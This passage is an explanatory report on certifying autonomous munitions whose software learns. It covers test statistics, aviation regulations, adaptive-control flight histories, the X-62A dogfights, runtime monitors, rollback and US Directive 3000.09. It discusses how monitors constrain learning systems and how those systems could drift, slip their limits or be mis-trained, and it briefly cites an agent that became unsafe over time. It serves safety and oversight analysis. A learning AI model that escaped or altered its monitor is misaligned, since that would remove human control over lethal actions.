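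Larger networks need more of these splits, and in the worst case the number doubles with each added unit like h₁. In 2017 Katz and colleagues applied a more sophisticated method to networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps uncrewed aircraft from colliding. Each network had five inputs and 300 units. They proved some safety properties and found inputs that violated others. In 2023 Ugare and colleagues showed that a verifier checking an updated network can reuse work from its check of the old one. This made checks 3.8 times faster on average for the collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times faster for small image classifiers.

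Verifiers have also handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for much narrower properties. For example, they might prove that the label on one picture of a vehicle won't change if every pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker. The proof doesn't cover a different picture of the same vehicle.

A drone with a bent wing could therefore relearn how to fly, accepting new parameters only after a verifier had proved that they would keep the bank angle within its limit. The munition's target classifier can't be verified this way, because nobody can write a formula that picks out every possible image of a civilian radar. Writing proofs faster doesn't solve that problem, so an army that updates the classifier still has to rely on statistical testing.

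## Why is a weapon that keeps learning hard to certify?

An authority that certifies a weapon relies on statistical tests, which describe the version that testers flew. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. The certifier decides whether the evidence meets a standard written beforehand, and most of the standards the paper reviews contain little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty.

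### What a certificate covers

Suppose the munition's certificate covers release 4.2 of its software, for attacks on air-defence radar vehicles in open country, and rests on tests of that release. The munition then learns during its first flight. The certificate still states the same use, but the changed model may no longer pick out the same objects as radar vehicles. The munition is also no longer running release 4.2, and nobody has given the changed software a new version number. The test results are still accurate for release 4.2, but they don't cover the changed software.

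A weapon that is retrained between releases is easier to certify than one that keeps learning in use, because testers can examine each new version before anyone flies it. A frozen model stays certified as long as the army keeps to the stated use.

A change after testing matters more in a weapon that nobody steers. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) found that American policy concentrates human control of such weapons at the design stage, where officials depend on verification and realistic testing. If a weapon changes after those tests, people lose some of that control.

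### How many trials one version needs

Suppose the army wants to show that the munition makes a wrong dive on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights. (The figure is only an illustration.) If the true rate is p, the chance of flying n independent trials without a wrong dive is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that

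failure rate < 3/n

If the true rate were higher than that, such a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials per version | Trials per year with weekly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 156,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.56 million |

If the munition makes one wrong dive during the trials, the last requirement rises from 30,000 trials to about 47,000, with no second failure allowed. Even 30,000 two-hour flights would take 60,000 hours. A hundred munitions flying round the clock would need 25 days to complete them, and by then the army would have three newer versions waiting.

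Testing every week also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version that fails on 1 flight in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a failure. If all 52 versions in a year were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass would be 93%. To hold that chance to 5% for the whole year, testers would need about 70,000 flights without a failure per version, or 3.6 million a year.

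An army needs far fewer test flights if it can accept more failures. If its alternative is artillery that often hits bystanders, it might reasonably accept a failure rate of 1 in 100, which takes 300 flights without a failure to show. A simulator can also run millions of flights. So the number of trials alone doesn't rule out certifying a weapon that people retrain every week.

Testing is a bigger obstacle for online learning. A munition that updates itself once a minute goes through 120 versions in a two-hour flight, and nobody has time to test any of them. Leaving the learning on during the trials doesn't help, because the 30,000 flights would then involve at least 30,000 versions, each with its own failure rate, and the 3/n rule assumes a single failure rate.

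### What an old test proves about a new version

Testers don't have to start from nothing after each update. If the new version fails in some situation, either the old version failed there too or the two versions acted differently. It follows that

Pr[new version fails] ≤ Pr[old version fails] + Pr[the two act differently]

Engineers can estimate how often two versions act differently by running both in the same situations. Suppose the trials put the old version's failure rate below 0.01%, and the new version acts differently in 1% of situations. The testers can then conclude only that the new failure rate is below 1.01%, a limit about a hundred times higher. If the munition goes through ten updates, each changing its behaviour in 1% of situations, the limit rises to 10.01%.

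This is a worst case, because it treats every difference as a new failure. Many differences will be harmless and some will be corrections, but analysts have to examine them to find out. If 1% of 30,000 simulated flights differ, analysts have 300 flights to judge. If none of the 300 is a new failure (a negative flip), the 3/n rule puts the rate of new failures below 0.01%, and the total below 0.02%. The total adds two limits, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in it is only 90%.

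The comparison therefore greatly reduces the human judgement needed, though the computer still has to run all 30,000 flights. If the munition's tactics have changed, the comparison also needs a simulator, because recordings from real flights show only what the sensors saw on the old version's route, and the new version may fly a different one.

### Conditions outside the sample

The 0.01% and 1% figures hold only for the kinds of situation that testers sampled, in the same proportions. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that machine learning usually depends on data points that are independent and come from one unchanging source, like repeated rolls of the same die. If real conditions differ even slightly from the training data, performance often drops, as with the forest-trained model in the desert.

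Suppose one flight in 100,000 passes a civilian radar with an unusual fault, and the munition dives on it every time. There is a 74% chance that 30,000 trials would include no such flight. In ordinary conditions this hardly matters, because it adds only 1 wrong dive in 100,000 flights. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can imitate the faulty signal in every village, and the munition may then dive wrongly on most flights. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that test-set accuracy can inspire too much confidence, especially in contested environments, because it assumes that most future data will look like past data.

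Testing in a simulator has a similar weakness. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended simulating thousands of cases and then flying real ones to check that the two agree at the extremes. It also noted that some Pentagon programmes had not kept their models up to date as the design changed. The inequality for two versions also applies when the simulator replaces the old version. If simulation and reality would end differently on 1% of flights, a simulated failure rate below 0.01% shows only that the real rate is below 1.01%, and more simulated flights can't bring that bound below 1%.

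For a weapon that learns, the simulator must also reproduce what the weapon would learn from in the field. If real radar crews switch off their radars when a munition flies low and simulated crews don't, the simulated munition will never learn the tactic that the real one learns.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers must define failure before they can count failures. A dive outside the search square is easy to define as a failure, but a dive on something that isn't a lawful target is much harder to define, because the same lorry may be a lawful target when it carries ammunition and not when it carries flour. Nobody has written a definition of "lawful target" that a computer could apply to every sensor reading. Testers therefore have to ask experts about the difficult cases, and if the experts disagree about 1 flight in 100, the trials can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

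The missing definition also breaks a method engineers use for ordinary safety-critical software. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes how designers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and then check each part of the design against them. With a trained network, they can't trace individual parameters back to a requirement. Another standard check, which measures how much of the code the tests run, gives them almost no information, because a network uses nearly all of its code on every input.

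Aviation engineers depend on such checks because flight trials alone can't show that an aircraft is safe enough. Regulators expect a catastrophic system failure on a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through trials alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

### Testing the learning process

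The FAA accepts that for a system that learns in service "it is not possible to qualify each version", and concludes that safety work has to address the learning itself. In principle, testers could do this with the same statistics by changing what counts as one trial. If a reusable munition learns over 50 flights, for example, one trial would consist of simulating all 50 flights and then examining the resulting system.

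To show that fewer than 1% of careers end badly, testers would need 300 careers with no bad ending. Checking the weapon at the end of each career with 30,000 simulated flights would take nine million flights, plus 15,000 for the learning. A large computer cluster might manage that if each simulated flight were quick to run.

Choosing which careers to test is harder. The Defense Science Board pointed out that a learning system's behaviour depends on the sequence of stimuli it receives. If a munition can meet 20 kinds of situation, ten encounters can come in about ten trillion different sequences. Testers can draw a random sample, but only if they know roughly how likely each sequence is. They also have to choose how long a career lasts. The customer-service agent that behaved well for 50 rounds and had become unsafe by round 60 would have passed a test that stopped at 50.

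Random sampling is less useful when an enemy can influence what the system learns. The Board warned that an adversary might "mis-train" a learning system by exposing it to misleading circumstances. A result that holds for 99% of randomly chosen careers offers little protection against an enemy who knows how to cause one of the other 1%.

### The Defense Science Board's finding and what has changed

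In the same study, the Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon's testing methods were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Such software behaves differently as it takes in more data, so nobody can test it exhaustively, and it may find better answers that its testers did not expect. The Board wanted testing to continue throughout the software's use, with frequent small releases and a way to return to an earlier one when users found the new behaviour unacceptable. It said this approach conflicted with the Pentagon's strict separation between tests during development and tests under operational conditions.

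The Board proposed trying new methods on logistics software first. An experienced supply officer can readily judge a plan for filling an order, and a bad plan usually wastes time or money. The munition's dives are harder to judge, and a wrong one may kill people before anyone has judged it. The Board hoped that lessons from logistics would carry over to harder cases.

Some of its advice fits badly with certification. It told operators to stop expecting weapons that "just work" and to spend time shaping their own "ever-evolving" copy. That might well produce a weapon better suited to each unit, but if a hundred units shape a hundred copies, a certifier needs evidence about each copy or about the process that shaped them all.

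The Board also suggested that researchers start from how people qualify other people, since humans learn constantly and we still trust many of them. A driving examiner watches one short drive and infers that the candidate can handle many other roads. This works because the examiner knows a lot about how people learn to drive. Testers know much less about which other abilities to expect from a network that passes a test.

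Since 2016 the Pentagon has issued manuals on testing AI, and researchers have developed many partial methods. Ellis and colleagues sorted these methods by whether they help while engineers build a system, while the army decides whether to accept it, or after it enters service. They found fewer mature test methods for software than for hardware, and fewer still for software that improves itself through learning.

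The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers military testing more broadly, calls for better use of digital engineering, modern test facilities, a trained workforce and changes to how the Pentagon oversees testing. These improvements would probably shorten the time between retraining a munition and fielding the new version. They would help less with a munition that changes in flight, because even a very fast test needs a version that doesn't change during the test.

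### How civil aviation treats learning systems

Civil aviation regulators have also had to decide how to handle aircraft software that learns. The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers will need new methods to show that a system complies. A manufacturer may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can update.

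The FAA treats AI that keeps learning as a research topic. It says such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification in service. It generally wants to gain experience with AI in lower-risk settings first, such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

The guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024 also applies to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and leaves out online learning. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which means evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, including its data. It can ask for this because the learning has finished before it gives approval.

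The guidance also limits what a frozen model may do. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA said that in airborne systems it would at first limit models trained on labelled data to grade C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data to grade D.

Industry has been writing a standard along similar lines. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) would cover only models trained on labelled data before use, up to grade C, according to a presentation to the FAA. Once on an aircraft, such a model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and the scheme has no category for a model partway between versions.

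The two standards bodies had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. The responsible group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

European regulators are also turning their guidance into formal requirements. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A summary by the website 120magl lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. Public comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

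In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Including reinforcement learning doesn't amount to accepting online learning, because engineers can train a model by reward in a simulator and freeze it before it flies. The agency's announcement of the draft doesn't mention systems that learn in service.

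An army could reasonably be less strict than these regulators. Passengers can fly on an aircraft without the new software, while soldiers may have to choose between an imperfect munition and a worse weapon. Accepting a higher failure rate would reduce the number of trials, but testers would still need a fixed version to test. Airliners also rarely face an opponent who deliberately feeds them misleading data. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". A munition that learns in battle gets part of that data from the enemy after it has been certified.

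## Can fixed limits around a learning system keep it predictable?

Certification needs something that stays the same. If part of a weapon keeps learning, engineers could build fixed limits around that part, certify the limits and let the learning continue inside them. Aircraft designers have tried versions of this since the 1960s, with mixed results.

### Aircraft that adjusted their own controls

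The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing in thin air. The third X-15 therefore carried a control system, the MH-96, that changed its own gain, which is how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error.

On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the accident to a motor in an onboard experiment. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from the motor disturbed the aircraft's systems. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), the aircraft slowly turned off its heading and went into a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. After three turns it came out of the spin into an upside-down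 dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. But the MH-96 did not start the emergency, and much else went wrong. Nobody had properly tested the experiment's motor, and ground controllers kept telling Adams he was doing well even though they had signs of a malfunction. Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, but apparently forgot. If he had switched it off, the oscillations would probably not have occurred.

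The MH-96 adapted in flight by a fixed rule rather than learning from experience as a neural network does. Its gain had an upper limit, but it could still shake the aircraft apart within that limit. Limiting a setting therefore doesn't necessarily limit behaviour. The backup was also weak because it depended on an overworked pilot remembering to use a switch.

The accident didn't end adaptive control. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, it was the only accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with such a system. Few crews have flown with one, however. NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket, uses some ideas from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

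In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15. The network added corrections to the commands of the ordinary control system. It adjusted its own parameters up to 80 times a second to reduce the difference between how the aircraft moved and how it was meant to move. This was online learning, with no person approving each change. Engineers capped the size of the parameters and set "dead zones" so that the network didn't adjust to small errors.

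To imitate damage, the engineers locked one of the two movable tail surfaces, which made the aircraft roll when the pilot only wanted to raise or lower the nose. Two pilots then tried to fly in close formation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. In one test, learning cut the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot said the aircraft felt less sluggish. The other pilot found that learning made the aircraft rock from side to side as he tried to steady it. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), he rated sideways control at 7 in two of his three tests. Without learning, he had rated the same task 3 or 4.

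The rocking came from the network for pitch (nose up or down), which had learned to respond to rolling. A larger value for one parameter in the roll network would have stopped the rocking, but the roll errors were too small to get past the dead zone, so the roll network never increased it. A limit that stops a system from overreacting can also stop it from correcting a fault. Although the F-15 had separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw, learning in one still disrupted another.

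### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt to test experimental control software. In September 2023, AI agents flew it in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16, with two pilots on board to supervise. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. AI agents had earlier won five out of five simulated dogfights against human pilots, but nobody had yet trained those agents to follow safety rules, such as not overstressing the aircraft.

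The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That averages nearly 4,800 lines per flight, which would be very unusual if each change needed a new certificate.

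The team could work this fast because it didn't change the protective system. The Air Current reports that a set of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said this kept the risk of every test no higher than that of a normal F-16 flight. Kohler adds that the pilots never had to use their own safety switch during the dogfights, though that doesn't show how often the automatic trips activated.

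The available accounts do not describe learning in flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers trained the agents in simulation, updated them using flight data and could fly the new versions within hours. Defense News reports that they sometimes uploaded changed software mid-flight. People still made those changes, so this was closer to rapid retraining than to online learning. The dogfights show that fixed limits can make it safe to test many versions, but they are not evidence about a system that changes itself.

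Later X-62A flights showed how much freedom agents still have within the limits. In 2025 students at the test pilot school flew agents that had learned in simulation to dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety limits. In April 2026 AI agents used a live infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of another aircraft in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A parallel programme tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator, but the article gives no results.

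### How a runtime monitor works

The safety trips are a kind of runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified component that can override a complex one. Its checks don't depend on how the complex component works. The learning system issues commands, such as "bank left", many times a second. For each one, the monitor calculates the path the aircraft would take if it followed the command until the next check and then switched to a backup controller. If the whole path stays within the limits, the command goes through. Otherwise, the monitor discards it and the backup controller flies the aircraft.

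In symbols:

command = u if P(x, u) stays inside S; otherwise b

Here u is the learning system's command, b is the backup's command, x is the aircraft's current position and motion, P(x, u) is the predicted path, and S is the set of permitted states.

This design can guarantee invariance, meaning that no version of the system ever takes a forbidden action. The aircraft must start in a state from which the backup can keep it within the limits. The monitor then passes a command only if the backup could still do so afterwards, so the aircraft never reaches a point where the backup would be too late. This argument holds whatever the system has learned, so engineers don't have to repeat it after each update. However, learning must not be able to alter the monitor, the backup or the limits. The sensors must also be accurate enough, and the predictions must allow for the worst case.

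The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system applies the same idea to a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to pull up and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then gives control back. It doesn't need to detect whether the pilot has blacked out or is looking the wrong way.

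The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s had credited it with saving at least ten pilots. One was a student who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. This is strong evidence that an automatic backup can work in service, although a count of rescues leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and times it intervened needlessly. Its task is also unusually easy, because the ground doesn't move and the map can be checked in advance. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, told Defense News that pilots still have to watch the terrain themselves.

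Disconnecting a learning system in time is difficult, as NASA's F-15 team discovered. The team worried most that a fault would make the network push a control surface hard to one side and hold it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulation of such a fault. The first monitor disconnected the network when the aircraft reached 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of rolling, the monitor never disconnected the network because the sideways force stayed below its limit.

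The team then built a floating limiter, which tracks how far and how fast the network's commands move in one direction. The commands can change quickly inside a window, but the window itself moves slowly. If a command stays at the edge, the limiter holds it back and stops the network's learning. If this lasts for a fraction of a second, the ordinary control system takes over. In the same simulated fault, the force peaked at about 2.3 g. But the limiter was sometimes too sensitive, and in some tests with severe simulated damage it disconnected the network almost as soon as the network was switched on.

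The munition's monitor would also have to act before the limit. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second and its backup can bank at up to 30°. Its turning radius is

R = v² / (g tan 30°) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 440 metres

If the munition is flying straight at the edge of its search square, the backup needs 440 metres to turn it parallel to the edge. A one-second delay adds 50 metres and an error in the estimated position might add 20, so the monitor has to step in about 510 metres before the edge to keep the munition inside the square. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would add roughly another 160 metres.

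Research on such monitors extends beyond fighter aircraft. Ellis and colleagues note that DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme combined proofs made during design with monitoring in use. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes an American programme that put similar protection around controllers trained by reinforcement learning to steer several satellites.

### Small updates, trial running and rollback

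A monitor can block a bad command, but engineers can also try to prevent a bad update. They might limit how much a single update can change the system:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ δ

The left-hand side measures the distance between the old and new parameters, and δ (delta) is the largest permitted step. But after 100 updates in the same direction, the parameters could be 100δ from where they started, so the engineers also need a limit on the total distance from the tested version, ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ D.

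A small change in parameters can still cause a large change in behaviour, so it would be better to limit changes in what the model does. The weather radar in the earlier example scored 0.84 in trials, and the munition dives on anything above 0.90. If each update can raise a score by at most 0.01, seven updates could make the weather radar a target. If the total rise can't exceed 0.05, its score can't go above 0.89. But the same limit would stop the munition from learning to recognise a disguised enemy radar whose score had fallen to 0.80. Engineers can also check scores only on the recordings they have, so a different weather radar might still cross the threshold.

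Another precaution, which engineers often call shadow mode, is to run the new version beside the old one without letting it control anything. Both receive the same sensor data, but the old version flies the aircraft while a computer records what the new one would have done. This works best when the right answer soon becomes known. For example, a new method of estimating position without GPS can be scored when the GPS signal returns. A target classifier is harder to score, because nobody in the air can tell whether a disputed vehicle was a radar. As with recorded flights, the new version also receives data only from the route the old one flies.

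If the new version fails, the system can roll back to an earlier one. That requires a complete earlier copy of everything that changed, including lasting memory, since restoring only the parameters would leave in place anything the system had learned and stored elsewhere. Switching versions in the middle of a manoeuvre can be dangerous. The F-15's pilots would accept a jolt of no more than 2 g up or down and 0.5 g sideways when the network disconnected. Rollback also can't undo an attack, and the earlier version may have its own faults, as it did at Knight Capital.

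### A Navy experiment with a system that keeps learning

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues combined several of these precautions in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023). They worked for the US Navy, which wanted software that could follow activity on an aircraft carrier's deck and keep learning as conditions changed. They tested the idea on a much simpler task, recognising small pictures of handwritten digits rotated to different angles.

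Several small networks classified each picture, and a manager weighted their answers by a trust rating for each network. Every network had a reserve set of parameters and an active set that kept learning. The active set could replace the reserve set only if the active set met the safety and performance standards and the reserve set was failing. An optional setting relaxed the second condition, so that the reserve set only had to be worse than the active set. A person also had to approve the replacement unless the operators had switched that requirement off. A monitor repeatedly tested the system on stored pictures to detect forgetting, and could alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

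One network, trained on digits turned by up to 10°, got every test picture right at 10° to 20° but only 22% right at 90° to 120°. The researchers then let the whole system learn as the angle kept increasing. When the pictures changed quickly, learning made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which the paper describes as slower, learning with frequent replacement kept the system accurate well beyond its original range. The monitor flagged versions that learned slowly or not at all. Each set of trials ran only three times, and the angle steps reported for the slow trials (5° to 20°) include the step reported for the fast ones (10°), so the boundary between success and failure is unclear.

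The main difficulty, which any fielded system would share, is that the monitor can't measure accuracy on new pictures because nobody has labelled them. Goodman and colleagues instead used signs of confidence and familiarity, which they found were correlated with accuracy. But a classifier can be confident and wrong, as when it reads an upside-down 6 as a 9. Similarly, this kind of monitor would not flag a munition whose score for a weather radar had risen to 0.93.

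### Approving one use at a time

An authority could also limit where and how people use a learning system. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose replacing a single yes-or-no certification decision with a list of approved uses, each paired with a context. For the munition, one pair might be "attack air-defence radars" and "open country in clear weather". The authority could add or remove pairs throughout the weapon's life as evidence comes in.

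They divide testing into three stages. Early testing uses models and simulations, sometimes before the system is built. Transitional testing puts the real system in deliberately difficult situations, under close control, to find where it fails. Confirmatory testing releases it for the approved uses under close monitoring. A system can move back a stage if it surprises its testers. They base this approach on how American regulators approve a drug, first for limited uses and later for wider ones.

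Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its radio connection, and might come down on a delivery robot. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 0.1% chance of losing the connection in each minute over a suburb and a 2% chance over a city. On a ten-minute flight, the chance of a forced landing is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1% in the suburb, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in the city

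If one forced landing in 100 hits the robot, the risk per flight is about 0.01% in the suburb and 0.18% in the city. An authority that accepts a risk of up to 0.1% could approve flights in the suburb but refuse them in the city. The designers could then let the drone land only on certain roofs and apply again.

Staged approval suits a frozen or retrained weapon better than one that learns during a mission. It works for drugs partly because the pills stay the same, whereas a munition that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that systems can change through learning, and say that the models of those systems should be updated too. But updating them requires new evidence, which a munition with no radio link cannot send back. In their example, the drone also has to cope with a robot that moves at random, whereas an enemy who knew the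 approved contexts would look for the most damaging place to put a decoy.

### The munition with fixed limits

Suppose engineers now fix everything about the munition except how it finds its way. It still searches a square 20 kilometres on a side for up to two hours and may attack one air-defence radar vehicle. Its target classifier is frozen. It can learn how the wind pushes it, which landmarks help when the enemy jams GPS, and which routes use less fuel. A runtime monitor checks every command, and learning can't change the monitor.

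| Fixed part | What it can guarantee | How the guarantee could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search square | No flight or attack outside it | The monitor has the wrong position |
| Two-hour limit | No attack after the time is up | The clock fails |
| One attack | No second attack | Hardly at all, since the only warhead destroys the munition |
| Target classifier | The same sensor data get the same answer as in trials | The answer was already wrong |

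The monitor must get the munition's position from a source that the learning can't affect. If it used the learned estimate, a learning error could move the munition out of the square while the monitor recorded that it was still inside. But an independent estimate gets worse without GPS. Suppose the error can grow by 30 metres a minute. After two hours it could be 3.6 kilometres in any direction, so the monitor would have to keep the estimated position at least that far from every edge. The permitted square would shrink from 20 to 12.8 kilometres on a side, or 41% of the original area. An army might be tempted to recover the lost area by using the learned estimate, but the monitor could then no longer guarantee that the munition would stay inside the square.

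The munition also needs a backup that is safe whenever the backup takes over. The F-15 could return to its ordinary controls, and the X-62A had a pilot. The munition could turn back towards the middle of the square, but eventually it would run out of fuel or time, so it would have to disarm itself or come down in a place people had chosen because it was empty.

None of this guarantees that the munition will find a radar, that the vehicle it attacks is one, or that people near a real target will be safe. Freezing the classifier doesn't keep the rate of wrong dives fixed either, because the learned route determines which images the classifier receives. As with the F-15's separate networks, learning in one function affects the results of another. A more efficient route that passed more civilian radars would cause more wrong dives, just as moving the munition from open country to a city would.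 The munition might also learn to fly low behind hills, where its camera would capture vehicles from untested angles.

Engineers could reduce this by fixing the permitted heights and camera angles and limiting the munition's time near buildings. Each extra limit would bring the munition closer to the version they tested and leave it less to learn.

### Can a monitor recognise a civilian?

A monitor can check position or time with a short calculation. But to check that a target isn't civilian, it has to interpret the same uncertain signals and images as the classifier it supervises, because engineers have no simple, reliable test for civilian radars that they could build into either one.

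A second classifier could still help if it were allowed only to cancel attacks. Suppose each classifier mistakes 5% of weather radars for targets. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of weather radars. But classifiers trained on similar recordings tend to fail on the same cases. If the second is wrong on half of the radars that fool the first, both are wrong on 2.5%. The second classifier would also cancel some attacks on real targets. If each classifier independently recognises 90% of enemy radars, both recognise 81%.

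This kind of check has one advantage over the monitor on an aircraft, because a munition can always call off its attack, while an aircraft has to keep flying when its sensors disagree. The monitor can therefore cancel the dive whenever the evidence is doubtful, without having to prove that the target is civilian. That would prevent many mistakes caused by poor images or unfamiliar objects, but not a confident mistake that both classifiers share. The monitor also can't determine what isn't visible, such as whether a lorry carries ammunition or flour.

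Before launch, people could also list every known weather radar, hospital and school in the square, and the monitor could block any dive within 500 metres of one. This check relies on position, so it needs no image recognition. It does not protect a civilian vehicle that drives into the square or a building that nobody listed.

The choice of square may be the most reliable protection. If the square contains no civilian radars and no civilians, a monitor that keeps the munition inside also keeps it away from them, whatever the munition has learned. This protection depends on how well the crew knows who and what will be there for the next two hours, which is much easier to know for empty desert than for farmland or a city.

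## What do defence ministries require when a weapon's software changes?

Suppose the army retrains the munition's target classifier to recognise radar vehicles under the enemy's new netting. Someone has to decide how much testing the new version needs and whether the officials who approved the old version must approve it too. The United States probably has the most detailed public rules on this, in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which it rewrote in 2023.

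### Regression tests and operating states

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applied to any change made after a weapon's initial operational test, in which troops try it under realistic conditions. It required engineers to run a regression test on the software, with automated tools where feasible, to check that the change had not weakened "critical safety features".

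The regression test also had to find any new operating states and any changes to the state transition matrix. An operating state is what the weapon is doing, and the matrix lists which states can follow which. The munition might have five states: flying to the area, searching, tracking, diving and aborting. It could go from searching to tracking and from tracking to diving, but not straight from searching to diving. If an update allowed that jump, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order a new test of the whole weapon.

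These triggers work better for written rules than for a trained model. An update could raise the weather radar's score above the threshold for a dive without changing the munition's five states or the permitted moves between them. A tester looking for new states would find none, even though the munition would now attack a civilian radar. The duty to test every change would still apply, but the directive doesn't specify whether a target classifier counts as a critical safety feature.

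The glossary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), reproduced by AGORA, defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". This could be read broadly to include the model's parameters, in which case a munition that updated itself once a minute would enter 120 untested states in a two-hour flight. On a narrower reading that excludes them, learning never creates a new state.

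### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test after a change | Regression test of the software | "Best-available" methods, with no mention of regression tests |
| New operating state | Testers must examine it | Testers examine it as the director of operational testing directs |
| New data | No mention | Tests must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data |
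| Monitoring after fielding | No mention | The weapon's owner must watch for changes that call for more tests |
| Renewed senior approval | No trigger for a weapon that already has approval | Required if a modified version "substantially" differs |

The 2023 version leaves more to the testers' judgement. That could help with trained models, because repeating old trials may miss a new kind of error. But it also makes the rules depend more on the director of operational testing. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

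The revised directive also treats fast correction as a safety requirement. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, tests must have shown that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a good reason to have a retraining process ready, but not to let the weapon retrain itself, since people would then have to work out how it had changed before they could correct it.

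Neither version mentions machine learning by name, and neither bans nor permits online learning. The 2023 text requires the military to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving its missions, but it gives no maximum failure rate and leaves other officials to set the numbers.

### Who has to approve a new version

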